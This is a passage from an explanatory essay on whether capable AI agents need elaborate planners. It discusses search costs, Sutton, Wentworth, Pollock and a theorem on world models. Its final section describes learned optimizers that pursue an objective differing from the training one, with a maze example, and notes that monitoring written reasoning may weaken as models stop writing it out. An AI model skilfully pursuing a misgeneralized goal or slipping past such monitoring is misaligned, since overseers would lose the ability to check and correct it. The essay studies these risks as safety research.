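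One of the real problem sets was the Tower of London, a puzzle that psychologists use to test planning, in which people move balls between pegs to match a picture. Astra answered 70% of these problems correctly without written reasoning, and GPT-5.5 answered 37%. On chess puzzles, Astra scored 78% and GPT-5.5 scored 34%. Astra did poorly on sudoku, scoring 31%.

Adding a count from 1 to 500 after each question raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points. The numbers contain no information about the problem, but they give the network more positions in which to compute before it answers. The Sokoban network also solved more levels when researchers made it wait before its first move. But on one test of strategic reasoning, a count to ten lowered Astra's score by 14 points. We can't tell from these scores whether Astra compares possible moves during the extra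 computation or does something else. Bush and colleagues had to find the Sokoban network's plans and change them before they could show that it was planning.

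## Does a more capable agent need a more elaborate planner?

On a fixed task, an agent usually needs less search as it improves. Soar turns the result of a search into a rule, so a Soar robot has to work out which exit to take only once. A chess network that has learned from a search engine can play very well while comparing only positions one move away. The best language-model agents complete long programming tasks in a loop that contains no planning algorithm. Perhaps a capable agent needs only good judgement, a good way of describing its problems and a large stock of skills, and its planner can stay as simple as Dörner's.

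But people give more capable agents harder tasks. A new employee might book flights, while an experienced one might organise the company's move to another city. Looking ahead is worthwhile in a task like this because the lease can't be cancelled, suppliers take months to deliver and the landlord bargains. If nobody in the company has organised a move before, there is also no routine to follow.

If an agent's heuristic leaves an average of k plausible actions at each step, and the agent has to look d steps ahead, it has to compare about k^d sequences. Better judgement reduces this number by lowering k, but longer tasks increase it by raising d.

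| Agent and task | k | d | Sequences to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, short task | 3 | 5 | 243 |
| Expert, short task | 1.5 | 5 | about 8 |
| Expert, long task | 1.5 | 20 | about 3,325 |
| Novice, long task | 3 | 20 | about 3.5 billion |

The expert does far less work than the novice on either task, but more work on the long task than the novice does on the short one. The expert would have to reduce k to about 1.3 to complete the long task with only 243 comparisons. The heuristic would also have to be more reliable, because a longer task has more steps at which it could wrongly rule out the right action.

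The same few lines of code can compare 243 sequences or 3,325, so an agent can search more without a more elaborate planner. Minsky calculated that subgoals would reduce the search, but the agent might then need extra mechanisms to find them.

### Cheap computation favours simple methods

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods which can use ever more computation, such as search and learning, win in the long run. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, with learning playing a larger part.

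This is a reason to expect capable agents to search a lot, but it also counts against elaborate planners. Sutton criticized researchers for building in their own ideas of how thinking works, which helps at first and then holds progress back. A planner with many hand-designed parts might be an example. So might a hand-designed representation, since Sutton says researchers shouldn't build in ideas about space and objects. An agent that needs the right representation would have to learn it.

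Sutton's evidence for search comes from two board games with exact rules. In his other two examples, speech recognition and computer vision, he credits statistics and learning. Learning can also replace some search, as the experiments with Hex showed, so we can't infer from his argument how much a capable agent will search when it acts.

### One search for many goals

The alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) argued in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* that training will probably produce a general-purpose search procedure that nobody designed. He defines general-purpose search as a process that takes any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan for achieving it.

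Such a process can rule out most plans without generating them in full. In his example, a busy person planning a trip to the grocery store first looks for a free hour, because time is the tightest constraint. There are shops almost everywhere, so the choice of shop can wait. Frozen food has to go straight home, which favours an hour late in the day.

Someone planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle can likewise look for a route to Sacramento first, using the same procedure with a different destination. Wentworth calls a search "retargetable" if it can accept new goals. He also says that heuristics tend to suit an environment rather than a particular goal. For example, someone with little free time should start with the calendar whether they are planning a shopping trip, a meeting or a holiday. If he is right, an agent in a familiar environment can keep k low even when its goal is new,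 and a new task needn't use up its stored knowledge as quickly as the office move example suggests.

He argues that training favours compact solutions. When a solution uses fewer of a network's parameters, the rest are free to vary, so more parameter settings produce that solution and training is more likely to find one. When the problems are varied, a single search procedure uses fewer parameters than a separate response to each problem. Thane Ruthenis added in a comment that the world also favours generality, because agents keep meeting situations they couldn't have memorised, and failing in some of them is fatal.

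Ivan Vendrov, another commenter, doubted the claim about compactness. He thought the usual training methods favour small parameter values, which isn't the same as favouring short programs. If training found compact solutions, he wrote, people should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 to a tenth of its size or less, but in practice they could shrink it only to about half before performance collapsed. Lucius Bushnaq replied that being able to discard half the parameters was already a lot. Even so, the post made Vendrov think search was more likely to emerge than he had believed.

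Nicholas Dupuis and the pseudonymous researcher janus raised further doubts in *Searching for Search* (2022). A chess program that searches may be much shorter than a book of memorised openings, but it takes more computation to run. A transformer also has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in a row. The layers don't share parameters, so a network that needs the same calculation at several stages has to learn it separately for each one. That removes much of the saving in Wentworth's argument. A transformer might rely on a "giant bag of heuristics" instead of search.

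These limits apply to one pass through the network. When a language model writes out its reasoning, its own words become input for the next pass, so it can reuse the same layers for as many steps as it is allowed. The doubts are therefore strongest for a model that has to answer immediately, and much weaker for the agents people now use.

### Pollock's master plan

The philosopher John Pollock developed OSCAR, one of the few architectures that relied on classical planning alone, yet he came to think that an agent in the open world can't aim for the best plan. His paper *Against Optimality* starts with an office robot that has to deliver a document to either of two offices. Delivering it to office 1 is worth 10 points, and delivering it to office 2 is worth 8. But delivering it to office 2 and then recharging the battery, which is worth another 5, scores 13, and delivering it to office 1 and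 recharging scores 15. Almost any plan has a rival that scores higher because it includes an extra errand. If the robot could adopt only a plan with no better rival, it would never do anything.

The robot could avoid this problem by comparing only plans that cover the rest of its existence, since nobody can add errands to those. But such a plan would need an action for every situation the robot might meet, and Pollock, like Ginsberg, thinks there are far too many to plan for. Pollock accepts that a machine with a narrow job, such as delivering mail, might manage with an optimal plan, but his argument concerns agents like a rover exploring an unknown planet.

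His alternative is for the agent to keep a master plan, which combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out. The agent repeatedly considers some change C to the master plan M, and makes the change if

EV(M with C) > EV(M),

where EV is the expected value, meaning the average value of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. A rover that discovers a chasm on its route changes the route and leaves its other plans alone. Pollock points out that otherwise he would have to replan his whole life to make a sandwich.

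This is close to hill-climbing, except that each step changes a plan instead of the world. Like hill-climbing, it can get stuck in a local optimum. Pollock describes a truck that has to deliver a ton of gold and a ton of silver, and risks damaging its springs if it carries both at once. Suppose each delivery is worth 10, each trip costs 1, and the risk to the springs costs 4 on average. Carrying both in one trip is worth 20 − 1 − 4 = 15, and making two trips is worth 18. An agent that starts from the one-trip plan and changes one thing at a time can't improve it. Cancelling the trip leaves 0, carrying only the gold is worth 9, and adding a separate trip for the gold costs 1 and gains nothing. To reach the two-trip plan, the agent has to cancel the original trip and add two others in a single change.

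Pollock therefore allows changes that remove and add several plans at once. In *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, Pollock (2003) acknowledges that this makes the possible changes far too numerous to try at random. He suggests working backwards from a goal to a rough plan, then looking for conflicts with the master plan and repairing them. So the outer loop is very simple, but the part that proposes changes may be quite elaborate. The scheme also assumes that most plans don't interfere with each other, which is less likely for a company moving to another city than for someone making a sandwich. Pollock hadn't built a planner of this kind, so he had no results to show how well it would work.

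One of Pollock's puzzles suggests that people find good changes easily. A table holds 300 blocks, each with its own button. Pressing a button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove the matching block, which earns $100 if it succeeds. About half the blocks are greasy, but nobody can see which. The arm always removes a clean block but removes a greasy one only 10% of the time. A player has 300 presses and can pay $1 between presses to see which blocks remain. Everyone Pollock asked quickly found the best plan, which is to press each button once and never look. He calculated that a planner considering every possible state of knowledge would have to handle more than 10^744 of them. None of the planners for uncertain problems that he had surveyed could solve the puzzle.

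A greedy rule also solves the puzzle, which seems impossibly complex only if the planner keeps track of everything. The first press of any button earns 0.55 × $100 − $2 = $53 on average. If a block is still there after one press, it must be greasy, so pressing again earns only $8.

An agent has to work out which effects of its actions are relevant while it plans. Pollock's *Planning Agents* gives the example of feeding a cat, which makes the cat slightly heavier. This matters only if the cat is standing on a board that is about to break. A programmer can't pick out the relevant effects beforehand without already having solved the problem. This is an argument for a more elaborate agent, but the extra complexity is in deciding how to represent the problem, which the Psi hypothesis takes for granted.

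### What a competent agent must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent which is good at enough long tasks must have learned how its world works. The proof assumes a world with finitely many states and fixed probabilities of moving between them, where the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

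Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain result. An observer who sees only how the agent acts when given different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ whose error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.2, the error is at most 0.08 for an agent that can handle 101 subgoals, and 0.008 for one that can handle 10,001.

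In the proof, an observer offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot is familiar with a sticky door. The observer asks it to try the door 100 times and to choose one of two goals, either that the door opens at most 60 times or that it opens more than 60 times. The robot has to show its choice by its first move. The observer then repeats the offer with other numbers in place of 60. If the robot switches goals at about 70, the observer can infer, without touching the door or looking inside the robot, that the door probably opens about 70% of the time.

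Richens and colleagues also tested the method on trained agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose some actions at random and to worlds the agent can only partly see.

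Richens and colleagues write that they have proved that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. In the theorem, "world model" means only a good estimate of the probabilities. People also use the term for other things, including video generators and learned simulators, according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026). This is partly why the conclusion sounds like support for elaborate planning. An enormous table with the right action for every situation and every goal would satisfy the theorem without ever searching. A hill-climber with a good enough heuristic for every goal would also satisfy it.

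The theorem rules out an agent that succeeds at many long tasks without knowing how its world works, which some followers of Brooks hoped to build. It doesn't apply to Tooth, the coffee-cup robot, which had only one job, or to an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover the probabilities from this second kind of agent's behaviour, even if it always acts perfectly. A more general agent therefore needs more knowledge, but the theorem doesn't settle whether it needs more search.

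### Why it matters for safety

An agent that searches for plans could fail differently from one that doesn't. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its inventor did the searching for a good design. Training can likewise produce a network that only follows good rules, or one that does its own searching. A network that searches may have a different objective from the one its programmers used in training.

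In one example, an agent learns to reach the doors in a set of mazes where every door is red. An agent that aims for red things would do equally well in training. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, it would find an efficient route to a red object instead of a door. An agent with only a collection of rules might also go wrong, but its rules would be more likely to fail in an unfamiliar layout. For a more powerful agent, skilfully pursuing the wrong goal is probably more dangerous than having rules that fail, though a misapplied rule can also do serious harm.

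Researchers would also have to inspect the two kinds of system differently. If an agent's search takes its goal as a separate input, they might be able to find that input, read it and replace it, which johnswentworth lists as a possible way to align such systems. If the agent is a collection of rules, there may be no single place to look, so researchers would have to test its behaviour in many situations. Even when a separate goal exists, it may be hard to find. *Searching for Search* gives the example of a study that seemed to find "king safety" inside AlphaZero but might have detected something correlated with it, such as the number of pieces on the board.

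The line between searching and following rules isn't sharp. The same chess network can play its top-ranked move or compare the positions one move away, and only the second clearly counts as search under Hubinger and colleagues' definition. People also disagree about whether evolution counts as search. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that their concern is a system that consistently pursues an unsafe objective, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

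The best evidence about what training produces comes from the Sokoban networks, which are also hard to classify. They form and revise plans, but the channels that hold those plans contain no record of the networks' preference for short routes. An attempt to read off such a network's complete objective could therefore miss part of it.

Large language models do some of their search in written reasoning, which people and monitoring programs can read. This part of the search is therefore easier to inspect than a planner hidden in a network, but that advantage may shrink as models get better at solving problems without writing out the steps.

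Some safety proposals need an accurate model of the world to check an agent's plans, and people may not have one in areas where the agent knows more than they do. Richens and colleagues also suggest that their theorem could be used to extract a model from the agent's own behaviour. This model would become more accurate as the agent became more capable. So far they have demonstrated this only in very small worlds. Because the method involves giving the agent goals and observing how it pursues them, it can reveal what the agent knows but not whether it has goals of its own.
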